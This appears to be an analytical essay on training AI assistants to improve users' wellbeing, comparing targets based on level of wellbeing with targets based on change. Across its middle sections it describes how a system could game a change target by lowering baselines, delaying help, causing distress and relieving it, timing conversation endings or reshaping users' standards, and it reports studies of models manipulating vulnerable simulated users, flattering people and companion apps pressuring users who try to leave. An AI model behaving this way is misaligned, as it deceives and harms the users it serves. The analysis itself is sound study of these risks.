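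On a set of everyday emotional situations, the trained assistant raised the average final emotional state from 4.58 to 4.86 out of 5. It also succeeded in an average of 1.87 turns instead of 3.03, so training on emotional change doesn't always lengthen conversations. The researchers didn't test the effect of removing only the emotional-change term, so its contribution to these results is unknown.

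They also report emotional gain per turn, which divides the rise in the user's state by the number of replies. This score can be higher when the assistant stops early. An assistant that raises a user's state from 2 to 4 in one reply gains 2 points per turn, while one that raises it from 2 to 5 in two replies gains 1.5, even though its user ends up feeling better.

### Better than the alternatives

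A third approach compares each reply with other replies the assistant could have given. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) developed it in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* for assistants that help people find information and make bookings. At a point in a conversation, the assistant writes several possible replies, and a simulated user reacts to each one. A positive reaction scores +1, a neutral one 0 and a negative one −1. The researchers subtract the average score from each reply's score and divide by the standard deviation to get what they call the emotion advantage.

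If four replies lead to reactions of 0, −1, −1 and −1, the average is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the first reply has an emotion advantage of about 1.7. It gets that score whether the user was furious or cheerful beforehand. A cheerful user would feel worse after any of the four replies, but the assistant would still learn to prefer the first because it did the least damage. The measure compares each reply with what would have happened after a different one, so it is closely related to counterfactual gain. But all the replies come from the same assistant, so it can't show whether the user would have been better off phoning the restaurant.

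The researchers combined this reward with one for completing the task. Their main results, from 3,000 simulated conversations per version, show the effects of using either reward alone.

| Training | Tasks completed | Average user sentiment (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No emotional information | 54.4% | 0.327 |
| Emotion labels, no rewards | 54.7% | 0.342 |
| Labels and emotion reward | 49.0% | 0.404 |
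| Labels and task reward | 56.9% | 0.339 |
| Labels and both rewards | 58.0% | 0.352 |

The emotion reward alone produced the most contented simulated users and the fewest completed tasks. It also led the assistant to leave out or invent more details. People who ask for a hotel room presumably care more about getting the room than about enjoying the conversation, so the most contented users were not the best served. This conflict isn't inevitable, since with another small model, Phi-3.5-mini, adding the emotion reward alone raised task completion from 47.5% to 49.8%.

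### Reporting level and change separately

Developers can also separate the two quantities when they evaluate an assistant. *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (Tan, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test with 328 emotional situations and 1,152 disturbing events, which interrupt the conversation and upset the simulated user again. For instance, someone who regrets their choices in life might have to hear about more successful relatives at a family gathering.

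One measure is the user's average emotional level. Another, emotional trajectory volatility, describes movement between emotional states. For each pair of states, it subtracts the probability of moving down from the probability of moving up, then multiplies the difference by the distance between the states. It gives extra weight to improvements from very low states. A third measure compares the average state before each exchange with the average state after it.

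Without the extra weight, the steady profile of 7s has an average of 7 and a movement score of 0. The rising profile (2, 3, 4, 5, 6) has an average of 4 and a movement score of 4, and the falling one has the same average and a movement score of −4. From both numbers, a reader can tell that the steady person is doing best and the falling one may need attention, which a single combined score would hide.

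The movement score would make a poor reward, however, because an assistant trained on it could raise it by upsetting the user. Suppose a user's states are 5, 3, 5, 5, 5, 5. The only move from 3 goes up to 5, so its estimated probability is 1. One of the four moves from 5 goes down to 3, so that probability is ¼. The score is 2 × (1 − ¼) = 1.5, while a user who stays at 5 throughout scores 0. A high score can still indicate that an assistant helps people recover in Tan and colleagues' work, because they introduce the upsets themselves in every assistant's conversations.

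### Simulated users and real ones

The results for MICA and EmoLLM, and the test by Tan and colleagues, all rest on simulated users. Zhang, Sun and colleagues replaced the judge used in training with two others and found that EMPA scores changed by no more than 2.7 points. This makes it less likely that their method exploits the quirks of one judge, but all the judges are language models and may make the same mistakes. Zhang, Li and colleagues had people rank 100 sets of conversations without knowing which system had produced them, and the rankers usually preferred the trained assistant. However, they were reading transcripts of conversations with simulated users.

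Simulated people may be easier to comfort than real ones. In *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that many language models are too agreeable when they play people, which makes the simulated conversations go too well. They therefore trained their simulator on real conversations, and trained an extra version on the least successful quarter. For their counselling assistant, they started from 1,053 conversations between two people in which the person seeking help had rated the strength of their negative emotion before and after. These ratings measure change in real people, but language models then wrote most of the additional training conversations and estimated the reward for each.

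The same researchers tested a second assistant, which asked for charitable donations of up to $2, on simulated users and real people. It raised $0.85 per simulated conversation, compared with $0.64 for the next best system. With 15 real people, the figures were $0.57 and $0.52. The large advantage in simulation had nearly disappeared, though the sample was small and the test measured donations rather than feelings.

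Feng and colleagues paid people to try their booking assistant and rate how they felt afterwards from 1 to 5. The version trained with both rewards averaged 4.22, the version without emotional training averaged 4.05, and an older emotional system averaged 3.86. Each had fewer than 100 ratings, and only the difference between 4.22 and 3.86 was statistically significant. The real users wrote much shorter messages than the simulated ones, since they mostly wanted to finish the task.

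Feelings are also hard to judge from text. Kim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement*, gave a sentiment classifier two replies from people seeking support. A perfunctory "Thank you" scored 0.758 for positivity, while a reply in which someone committed to a change but admitted it would be hard scored 0.583. An assistant rewarded for that score would do better by getting people to thank it than by helping them face a difficult decision. Kim and colleagues instead reward their assistant when the simulated user then expresses values the assistant was trying to encourage, such as self-direction or benevolence. They had found that people whose distress fell most in real support conversations expressed more such values near the end (7.9 on average, against 6.5 for the others). This is a correlation, and people who already feel better may find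 it easier to talk about what matters to them.

Three studies of real users suggest that a good conversation may do little for wellbeing in the following weeks. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau and colleagues randomly assigned people either to get advice from an AI model on topics such as health or relationships, or to chat casually with it. Most of those who received advice later said they had followed it, but their wellbeing was no higher than that of the people who had chatted casually. Anderson and colleagues cite this study as evidence that assistants don't yet serve people well when giving such advice.

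In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had people talk for a month with AI models made more or less eager to form a relationship. Over the month, participants enjoyed the eager models less but showed more signs of attachment to them, and the researchers found no clear benefit to participants' psychological or social health. A reward based on the change in mood during each chat might not have reflected either the growing attachment or the lack of lasting benefit.

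Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) comes closest to measuring what these training methods reward. It found that people's language was usually slightly more positive at the end of supportive conversations than at the beginning. Anthropic cautioned that the finding described what people wrote in single conversations and did not establish a lasting benefit. The study also had no comparison group, and people who seek support when upset might have felt a little better half an hour later anyway.

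### What companies say they aim for

AI companies publish aims that are broader than improving a user's mood by the end of a chat. OpenAI said in 2025 that it cares less about how much time people spend in ChatGPT than about whether they leave having done what they came for. Anthropic's constitution says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted person who cares about us is engaging, so that people return because it adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion. A conversation could have rising scores for thirty turns and still fail by either standard.

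These aims don't show what the companies reward in training. OpenAI has had to withdraw updates that made its assistant too flattering, so training can produce behaviour that differs from a company's stated aim. Anderson and colleagues want providers to disclose whether each mode of an assistant is optimised for engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes, and to rerun the same wellbeing tests after every major update.

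### A wellbeing mode that people choose

Their main proposal is that every provider should offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode optimised for long-term wellbeing. The user would also choose the assistant's role. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. When the assistant disagrees, it should briefly explain why, based on the user's goals or the evidence, and the user should be able to overrule it.

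When Anderson and colleagues call for training on "the trajectory, not the next response", they again mean a long time horizon. In one of their examples, a user keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but after several weeks of it the user may have put off looking honestly at the relationship. To detect this, Anderson and colleagues suggest asking volunteers days or weeks later about regret, clarity or satisfaction with life. Most of these are levels, measured after a delay. Progress towards a goal is a kind of change, but the user chooses the goal, and the assistant wouldn't get extra reward for a rise in mood.

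Developers could use three kinds of training signal, from cheapest to most expensive. A judge could score single replies for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. A model could learn to predict a conversation's outcome from part of it. Or developers could find out which conversations people later regretted and train the assistant to prefer the others. Only the last uses people's outcomes directly, and the first two are only as good as the evidence linking them to those outcomes. MICA is closest to the first kind, but its developers have not checked its scores against what happens to people later.

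One of the four objections Anderson and colleagues answer is that assistants should keep giving users what they prefer, because one trained for wellbeing would be preachy and intrusive. They reply that the ordinary mode would remain, and that preferences work well for tasks such as coding or summarising. Keeping the ordinary mode deals with the annoyance but also limits the benefit, since the people most attached to constant reassurance may be the least likely to turn on a mode that withholds it.

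Another worry is that long-term outcomes are too noisy to measure and too private to collect. Proponents of measuring them accept both difficulties and propose collecting as little data as possible, only from people who agree. They add that companies already optimise for engagement, which can affect people's lives for years without anyone checking. That is a good reason to start measuring, but a weaker reason to train on the answers straight away. They suggest using follow-up surveys for evaluation first, and for training only once researchers have validated them. Volunteers for a wellbeing mode will differ from other users, so a fair test would have to assign some volunteers to the ordinary mode at random.

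Any assistant mode aimed at improving wellbeing can be accused of paternalism, for imposing somebody's idea of a good life. One defence is that users can choose the mode, see the assistant's reasons and switch the mode off, although defaults and labels still steer people. A reward based on a judge's opinion of the user's emotional needs is more open to this charge than one based on the user's stated goals, because the user may never learn what the judge was looking for.

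Finally, companies might add features around the model instead of changing its training, such as a menu of roles or a reminder to take a break. Anderson and colleagues think such features help but will have to keep counteracting the model's learned tendency to seek approval. The strength of this argument depends on how well instructions can override training. Companies could test this by comparing a model specially trained as a coach with an ordinary model told to act as one.

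## How could a system show improvement without helping anyone?

A change score rises when a person becomes better off, but it also rises if the earlier reading was too low, if the later one was taken at an unusually good moment, or if the person has started to use the scale differently. Training reinforces any behaviour that produces these effects, because the reward is the same whatever caused the rise.

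There appears to be no published case of a deployed system exploiting a wellbeing target based on change. The evidence that this could happen comes from people with similar incentives, AI systems with other goals, and arithmetic.

### Lowering the starting point

An app could ask new users about their mood at sign-up and again a week later, then keep whichever sign-up questions lead to the larger rise. One version asks about mood straight away. Another first asks users to list their regrets and the friends they have lost, and someone who would have answered 6 answers 4 instead. If their mood is back at 6 a week later, the version with the list shows a gain of 2 points and the plain version shows none, so the app adopts the list. This case is only a prediction.

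A system can also make later gains look larger by withholding help at first, and a slope target rewards this. Economic planners have long faced a similar problem, because they often base a factory's next target on its current output. Weitzman (1980) analysed the resulting trade-off in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*. Producing more earns a factory a higher reward now but a harder target later, so it may do better by producing less than it could.

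If the makers of a wellbeing app were judged by their employer on the number of months in which a user improved, they would have to choose how quickly their assistant should help. It could raise someone's wellbeing from 4 to 8 at once or by a point a month, and the slower route would count as four months of improvement instead of one.

| | Wellbeing over four months | Total | Months with a rise |
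|---|---|---|---|
| Help at once | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 32 | 1 |
| Help in instalments | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 26 | 4 |

The best evidence comes by analogy from experiments on work. Workers may hold back if they expect firms to respond to higher output by demanding more or cutting pay. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) observed substantial effects of this kind, but they nearly disappeared when the researchers introduced competition. Competition might protect an app's users less, because someone who improves by a point a month can't easily tell that they could have improved faster.

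An outside researcher could detect a lowered baseline by measuring people's mood before they open the app. Designers could check for delayed help by training a second version on the level of wellbeing and comparing users' scores in the first month. If similar people reach a wellbeing score of 8 with that version and only 5 with the version trained on improvement, training on improvement is probably delaying help.

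### Causing distress and relieving it

Penalising falls in mood as much as rises are rewarded stops a system from gaining reward by upsetting people and then comforting them, but only if somebody measures the falls. Suppose an assistant's reward is the change in a user's mood during each daily chat, so falls between chats don't count. The user arrives at 5, leaves at 7 and is back at 5 the next morning. After 30 chats, the assistant has 60 points and the user is where they started. If the assistant made parting more painful, so that the user arrived at 4 each day and still left at 7, it would get 90 points.

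Kirk and colleagues found something similar in a month-long experiment with more than 2,000 UK adults, though nobody had rewarded the AI models for relieving distress. After each chat, people's mood was about 2.5 points out of 100 better with the friendly models, which tried to form a relationship, than with the distant ones. That advantage shrank over the month and brought no lasting benefit.

Participants became sadder about their conversations ending, by about 2 points a week on average and faster with the friendly models. Most of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The experiment doesn't show that sadness about one chat ending made the next feel better, so the full cycle of distress and relief is still a prediction.

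Designers can look for the cycle by separately adding up the changes during chats and the changes between them, which together equal the change over the whole month. In the example above, the chats add 60 points and the gaps between them subtract 60. Good moods fade anyway, so a fall between chats isn't proof of harm. Asking both users and non-users how they feel at random times would show whether users feel worse than others when away from the assistant.

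### Changing what people expect and remember

An assistant could also improve someone's mood by making them pessimistic beforehand. In the mood equation from the betting experiments, a player with an even chance of winning £10 expects £5, so a win brings a surprise of +5. If an assistant convinces the player that the chance is only one in ten, the expected value drops to £1 and the same win brings a surprise of +9. The player feels worse while waiting and better after winning, and both effects increase the improvement that a change target measures.

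The evidence for this comes from small bets, not from assistants that lower people's hopes, so it applies only by analogy. Designers could test whether an assistant lowers hopes too far by comparing its forecasts with results. If an assistant tells 100 job applicants that they each have a 20% chance of being hired and 50 are hired, it is making people too pessimistic.

When an app asks only at the end how much better people feel, they compare their current mood with their memory of how they felt at the start. Someone whose mood was 6 in both January and June might have spent the months between being told how much they had improved. If they now remember January as a 4, they will report a gain of 2 points.

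People often remember their past selves as worse than they were, even without encouragement. In *From chump to champ* (2001), participants were more critical of their distant past selves than of their present ones, even when ratings made at the time showed no improvement. The proposed explanation is that criticizing a distant past self helps people feel good about who they are now.

The same thing can happen with real improvements. *A comparison of conventional and retrospective measures of change in symptoms* followed patients who had hernia or gallbladder operations. Their symptoms improved a lot, but the improvement looked even larger when patients looked back than when researchers compared scores from before and after. The gap was wider six months after the operation than shortly after it. *A Narrative Literature Review of Bias in Collecting Patient Reported Outcomes Measures* describes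 two studies in which spinal surgery patients, a year later, recalled their earlier condition as worse than they had rated it at the time. It also cites a review that reached a different conclusion about relying on recall.

Researchers have observed the distortion, but the claim that an AI system would use it is a prediction. To test it, researchers can keep people's original ratings and later ask them what ratings they remember giving. If users remember a lower starting point than they reported, and people without the app don't, the app is probably affecting their memory.

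### Choosing when the experience ends

A system that influences when a conversation stops can also influence the last mood reading. For example, a user's mood after each reply might be equally likely to be 4, 5 or 6, whatever the assistant writes. The assistant ends the chat at the first 6, or after five replies without one. The chance of five replies without a 6 is (2/3)⁵, or about 13%, so about 87% of chats end on a 6. The average final reading is 5.8, although the user's average mood is 5 and the assistant has no effect on it.

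Without ending a conversation itself, an assistant could make it more likely to end when the user is in a good mood by wrapping up after a cheerful message and asking another question after a gloomy one. MICA's conversations grew longer when training gave more weight to later gains, but that doesn't show that the assistant was waiting for a good moment to stop.

Some commercial apps already try to keep people from leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the app before saying goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59%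 for PolyBuzz. None of the replies from the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, did so.

The researchers then had 1,161 adults chat with a companion app for 15 minutes and say goodbye, and randomly varied the app's reply to the goodbye. Another 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The neutral reply was blander in this second study.

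| Companion's reply to a goodbye | Extra seconds in the chat | Extra messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

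The reply that was best at keeping people in the conversation was also one of the least likely to put them off. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. People told that the companion had one more thing to say were curious, while the other replies mostly drew short, annoyed answers or polite ones. In a sample of the conversations that continued, about three quarters of people said again that they wanted to leave. According to a later summary by the HBS AI Institute (2026), curiosity had less effect when people saw the reply as manipulative.

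The study is direct evidence that systems influence how conversations end, but it is only analogous evidence about systems that target improvement in wellbeing, because these apps make money from engagement. Targeting improvement would add an incentive to delay people who try to leave while upset, because their last reading would be low. Designers can prevent this by taking the last reading at a fixed time, such as nine o'clock each evening. They can also count how many messages the system sends after a user's first goodbye.

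### Signing up at a low point

People often look for help when they feel unusually bad, and many would feel better later without it. This is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. A low score usually reflects both a person's lasting situation and something temporary, such as a bad week.

The size of the effect depends on how strongly two readings from the same person correlate. If scores have the same average and spread both times, and follow a straight-line relationship, then:

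Expected later distance from average = correlation × first distance from average

If the correlation between earlier and later wellbeing scores is 0.5, people who sign up when they are two standard deviations below the mean will later average one below it, even without help. With a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1.5, their average score rises from 4 to 5.5. If the correlation is 0.8, it rises by only 0.4 standard deviations, or 0.6 points.

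The formula also applies to people who sign up in an unusually good period. Those who start two standard deviations above average will fall by one, and under a change target that fall counts against the system. A system that controls its own advertising could therefore raise its score by advertising when people are likely to feel low, such as late at night or after their football team loses. Nobody appears to have caught a system doing this, but under the stated conditions the apparent gains follow from the arithmetic.

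One check is to measure people twice before the app intervenes. If the correlation between any two readings is 0.5, people who were two standard deviations below average at the first reading will average one below at the second and, if the app has no effect, at later readings too. A stronger check is to make a randomly chosen group wait for the app and see whether they improve as much as the people using it.

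Random assignment can reveal effects that can't be seen in before-and-after scores. Kirk and colleagues randomly chose whether participants discussed personal matters or British politics with the AI. After a month, emotional health was slightly worse (by 0.06 standard deviations) in the group that discussed personal matters than in the group that discussed politics. Regression to the mean can't explain the difference, because it should affect both groups equally.

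### Changing the user's standards

How people rate their lives depends on what they want, and an AI system can change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling truly satisfied. If she goes from 5 to 8 on a satisfaction scale, this counts as a success under both a level target and a change target.

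In Carroll and colleagues' model, the reward for an action, R_θ, depends on θ, the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions at a given time. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world. The same action can therefore be good by the person's standards at one time and terrible by their standards at another, and the model doesn't determine which standards should count.

In another example, Bob would rate being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but at +100 once he believed them. If the system shows them three times and each showing is scored by Bob's standards at that moment, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Over any period longer than two steps, a system that maximises this total will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, in similar cases, a system that plans far enough ahead will change people's standards if people are more satisfied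 on average under the new ones.

They compare eight objectives and find a problem with each.

| Whose standards count? | Problem |
|---|---|
| The person's standards at each moment | Rewards moving people to standards that are easier to satisfy |
| Their standards at the end | Gives even more reason to influence them, since earlier objections don't count |
| Their standards at the start | Can prevent people from changing their minds, or make them miserable later |
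| The standards they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping them improve those standards, and can still cause harmful influence |
| Their standards at each moment, with a ban on influencing them | May leave the system almost nothing it can do |
| Their standards now, looking only one step ahead | Still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait, and limits useful planning |
| One set of standards chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still push the person away from it |
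| Every set of standards the person could have | Often allows only inaction, because the standards disagree |

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with how the person's standards would have developed if the system had done nothing. This accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, but it doesn't distinguish good influences from bad ones. A therapist may help someone stop measuring their worth by their salary, and a manipulative employer may encourage the same change to avoid paying them more.

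Later experiments show that systems can learn to exploit people's weaknesses, as the formal analysis predicts. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. Some of these users wanted encouragement to take drugs or commit violence, and the model learned to give it. When only 2% of users would reward such replies, the model learned to recognise those users from their background and treated everyone else normally. Extra safety training did little to stop this, and screening out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

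In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose controlling how people's preferences develop. They want preferences to remain coherent, rest on good information, be protected from manipulation, and be ones people endorse on reflection. They point out that schools and anti-smoking programmes shape preferences deliberately, so influence isn't always a failure. But they note that asking people what they want can change their answer, which makes these criteria hard to measure.

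Even without an AI system, a change in standards can make it unclear whether someone has improved. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* describes a patient who rated his health 3 out of 10 before a prostate operation and 5 six months after it. He now thinks his earlier health deserved a 9, because he hadn't known how bad the symptoms could get, and he remembers having rated it 6. Depending on which earlier rating is used, his health has improved by 2 points, worsened by 4 or worsened by 1.

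Asking people today to rate both their past and present wellbeing gives them a single standard but makes the result depend on memory. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* describes this as exchanging one kind of bias for another. *Is retrospective assessment of health-related quality of life valid?* also describes both retrospective and conventional ratings as open to bias.

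A better check is to have users rate the same short description of an invented person's life at both times. If they give it a 5 in January and a 7 in June, their use of the scale has probably shifted, and a similar rise in the ratings of their own lives may mean little. This check wouldn't detect Alice's case, because she could use the scale consistently but want something different. To detect that, a designer needs to record what she asked for at the beginning and what she eats now.

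### How level targets fail

A level target can favour comfort now even if it leaves the person worse off later. In a study by Kirk and colleagues, people found friendly models 11 points more engaging than distant ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings of helpfulness didn't differ overall. A developer who trained on first-session ratings would overestimate how much people would go on liking a friendly assistant. Repeating the measurement weeks later reveals the decline, and a target with a longer horizon can account for it.

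Flattery, or sycophancy, is a problem for any target based on how people feel about a reply. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Forum members had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models approved of the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average.

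Cheng and colleagues also had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a flattering or a more critical model. After one conversation, those who talked to the flattering model were about 25% more convinced they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In all three experiments in the study, participants trusted the flattering replies more and were more inclined to use the model again. In a related experiment with written replies, a warm or neutral tone made no difference, so a cooler style probably wouldn't solve the problem.

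A change target would also reward this kind of flattery, because people who arrive feeling guilty may leave feeling vindicated. Designers can detect it by testing assistants on disputes where the user is clearly wrong, and by asking people weeks later whether they made up with the other person.

Level targets can also lead a system to favour people who are easily pleased. An app with ten users at 5 could raise its average to 7 by attracting ten more at 9, without making anyone better off. This is a prediction, and following the same people over time would show whether an average had risen this way. The nearest evidence is Williams and colleagues' experiment, in which the model singled out users whose approval was easy to win. Averages would hide that behaviour, so designers should separately examine how a system treats each kind of user.

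### Which failures come from rewarding change?

Scoring a system on change from a baseline creates new ways to fail, because a low first reading can raise its score. A falsely high last reading can usually raise a level score too.

| Failure | Could it also raise a level score? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering the start or delaying help | No | Analogous: people restricting output at work |
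| Causing distress and relieving it | Only if nobody measures the distress | Analogous: a month of chats with AI |
| Making people remember a worse past | No | Observed in patients, predicted for AI |
| Lowering expectations | Yes, after the result | Analogous: betting games |
| Choosing the ending | Yes, if the score uses the last reading | Observed in apps that profit from engagement |
| Recruiting people at a low point | No, it lowers the average | Predicted from arithmetic |
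| Changing people's standards | Yes | Predicted by a formal model, with related manipulation of simulated users |

A system judged by how much people's wellbeing improves can score well by recruiting them on their worst days, since many would have recovered anyway. Recruiting people who are already happy and will stay that way would not raise its score, though it would if the target were the level of wellbeing.

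## Can level and change be combined without neglecting people who cannot improve?

Some people have little or no room to improve. Someone whose wellbeing is 9 out of 10 can gain at most one point. Someone with a terminal illness will probably get worse whatever anyone does. A person whose partner has just died may need months to feel better and may not want an app to hurry them. A target that rewards only change gives all of them low scores, even when a system helps them a great deal.

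Suppose an assistant has three users.

| User | Wellbeing at the start | Wellbeing at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing well | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Recovering | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| Dying | 6 | 4 | −2 |

Without the assistant, the dying user would have gone from 6 to 2. They have the lowest change score of the three, but they end up 2 points better off than they would have been.

If the assistant has to serve all three, it still has a reason to help the dying user, because a change of −2 scores higher than −4. The risk of neglect is greater when the score affects whom the assistant serves, because dropping the dying user raises the average change from 0 to 1. The average level has the same weakness, since it would rise from 6 to 7.

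A change target can also fail to reward good care when nobody can alter the final outcome. Suppose a dying person's wellbeing would go 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 over five weeks, and good care would make it 6, 6, 6, 4, 2. The care adds 4 points to the total. But in both cases the change from the first week to the last is −4 and the fitted slope is −1, so an AI scored on either measure would get no credit for the care.

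Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has had trouble with this. CMS, the agency that runs it, says in its *Jimmo Settlement* notice that cover for skilled nursing and therapy depends on whether patients need skilled care, not on whether they could improve, so care that slows a decline qualifies. In 2016, however, CMS began a trial in nine states that tied payments for home health care to quality scores. The Center for Medicare Advocacy objected in 2021 that these scores mostly measured improvement, so agencies could lose money by taking patients with chronic conditions. CMS had earlier replied that it knew of no stabilisation measure that could meaningfully compare agencies. The Center based its argument on the incentives and gave no figures for patients whom agencies had turned away.

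A 2026 table of measures from CMS includes one for stabilisation in grooming, the share of patients whose ability to groom themselves improved or stayed the same. CMS does not post the results on its public comparison site. Even a measure like this would count the dying user as a failure because they got worse, although they declined more slowly than they otherwise would have.

### How schools and clinics score progress

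Governments can judge schools by attainment, such as the share of pupils who reach a set standard, or by growth, meaning how much pupils' scores rise over a year. Supporters of growth measures argue that schools can't control how much children know when they arrive. Critics object that a growth target doesn't require pupils to reach any particular standard.

There is good evidence that growth is the better guide to what a school contributes. In *Race and the Mismeasure of School Quality*, Angrist, Hull and colleagues (2024) tested attainment and growth ratings in New York and Denver, where lottery numbers help decide which middle school some children attend. Because chance sends similar children to different schools, differences in their later test scores reveal the schools' effects. In New York, attainment ratings explained about 5% of the variation in those effects, and growth ratings explained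 57%. In Denver, the figures were 22% and 74%.

The growth ratings were still biased towards schools with more White pupils, although Angrist and colleagues found no significant link in either city between the share of White pupils and how much a school raised scores. An app that attracted people who were about to recover anyway would similarly look better than it was.

I think the case for measuring growth is weaker for wellbeing than for schools. Nearly all children know more at the end of a school year than at the start, so a school with no growth has probably done something wrong, but an assistant with many dying users may show no growth through no fault of its own. Education Next's *Making Sure School Performance Measures Provide the Right Diagnosis* separates how students are doing from what the school contributes. A designer can likewise use a low level of wellbeing to identify who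 needs help, even if it doesn't show whether the help is working.

The two kinds of target also affect which pupils get attention. *Status versus Growth* (Ladd and Lauen, 2009) studied North Carolina, where the state paid teachers bonuses for growth and a federal law later penalised schools with too few pupils at the required standard. For the year after a school missed a target, the study compared each group of pupils with those just above the standard.

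After a school missed its growth target, its weakest maths pupils gained about 0.06 standard deviations and its strongest about 0.04. The weakest readers did not gain significantly. After a school missed only its attainment target, the weakest pupils gained in both subjects, but the strongest did worse, especially in reading. Ladd and Lauen found little sign that schools gave up on the weakest pupils under either target. They suggest North Carolina's low standard may explain this, since earlier research in Chicago found that schools concentrated on pupils near the middle.

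The loss among strong readers probably comes from the pass mark, because a school gets no extra credit for a pupil already well above it. Likewise, a wellbeing target of "at least 7" would give a system no reason to prevent a user's score from falling from 9 to 8, whereas a target that counts every point would give it one.

England's public therapy programme for anxiety and depression measures both change and level. A patient has reliably improved if their symptoms fall by more than the questionnaires' measurement error. To have reliably recovered, they must also start above a clinical cut-off and finish below it. NHS England's *Service standards* set targets of 69% for improvement and 51% for recovery. Its *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics* for May 2026 put the actual rates at 68.6% and 48.1%. The gap between the two rates represents patients who improved but did not recover. A patient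 whose treatment only kept a severe depression from getting worse counts towards neither target.

### A level total with a bonus for improvement

A designer who believes that gains are good in themselves could add a bonus to a level target:

Score = w_1 + w_2 + … + w_T + k × slope

Here T is the number of days and k is the weight on the slope. The slope gives early days negative weights, so k has to be small enough that making a day worse never raises the score.

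The limit depends on the first day's weight, which is the most negative. A day's weight in the slope is its distance from the average day number, divided by the sum of the squares of those distances. The first day is (T − 1)/2 below the average, and the squares add up to T(T − 1)(T + 1)/12, so its weight is −6/(T(T + 1)).

The first day also counts once in the total, so its weight in the whole score is 1 − 6k/(T(T + 1)). This is positive as long as:

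k < T(T + 1)/6

The limit is 5 for five days and 155 for 30 days. Every later day has a higher weight than the first, so the same limit protects those days too.

When k is 2, the rising profile (2, 3, 4, 5, 6) scores 22, the falling one scores 18, and the steady profile of 7s scores 35. Improvement scores higher than decline when totals are equal, but the steady profile still ranks first. A worse day that brings no later benefit never raises the score. The designer also doesn't have to estimate what would have happened without the system.

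However, the limit does not prevent the system from delaying help. If k is 4, the five days have weights of 0.2, 0.6, 1, 1.4 and 1.8. Two points of relief on day one then add 0.4 to the score, while a single point on day five adds 1.8. A system that could provide only one of these would wait, which is bad for anyone in pain and worse for someone who may not live until day five.

The limit also shrinks when the period is shorter than planned. If a user dies after three days and the designer fits the slope to those three, the limit drops from 5 to 2. With k at 4, the first day would then have a weight of −1, and the system could raise its score by making that day worse. For two days the limit is 1. But over 30 days, setting k at 1 gives every day a weight between 0.99 and 1.01, so a bonus small enough to be safe for two days does little more than break ties over a month.

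### Gain over what would have happened

Counterfactual gain captures the help given to the dying user because it compares the 4 they reached with the 2 they would have reached without the assistant. Suppose that without it, the user who is doing well would have stayed at 9 and the recovering user would still have reached 5. The gain is then 0 for each of them and 2 for the dying user. The assistant has helped only the person with the worst change score, and dropping that person would reduce its total gain from 2 to 0.

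When a system is choosing what to do for one user, targeting counterfactual gain leads to the same choices as targeting level. The level the user would have reached without the system is fixed, so the plan with the highest level also has the highest gain. The two targets differ when someone has to decide whom to serve or whether the system works well.

Researchers can estimate the gain by comparing randomly assigned groups, as with a new feed, but they have to report it separately for people who are dying. If these people make up 1% of users, a gain of 2 points for them adds only 0.02 points to the overall average, which is easy to miss.

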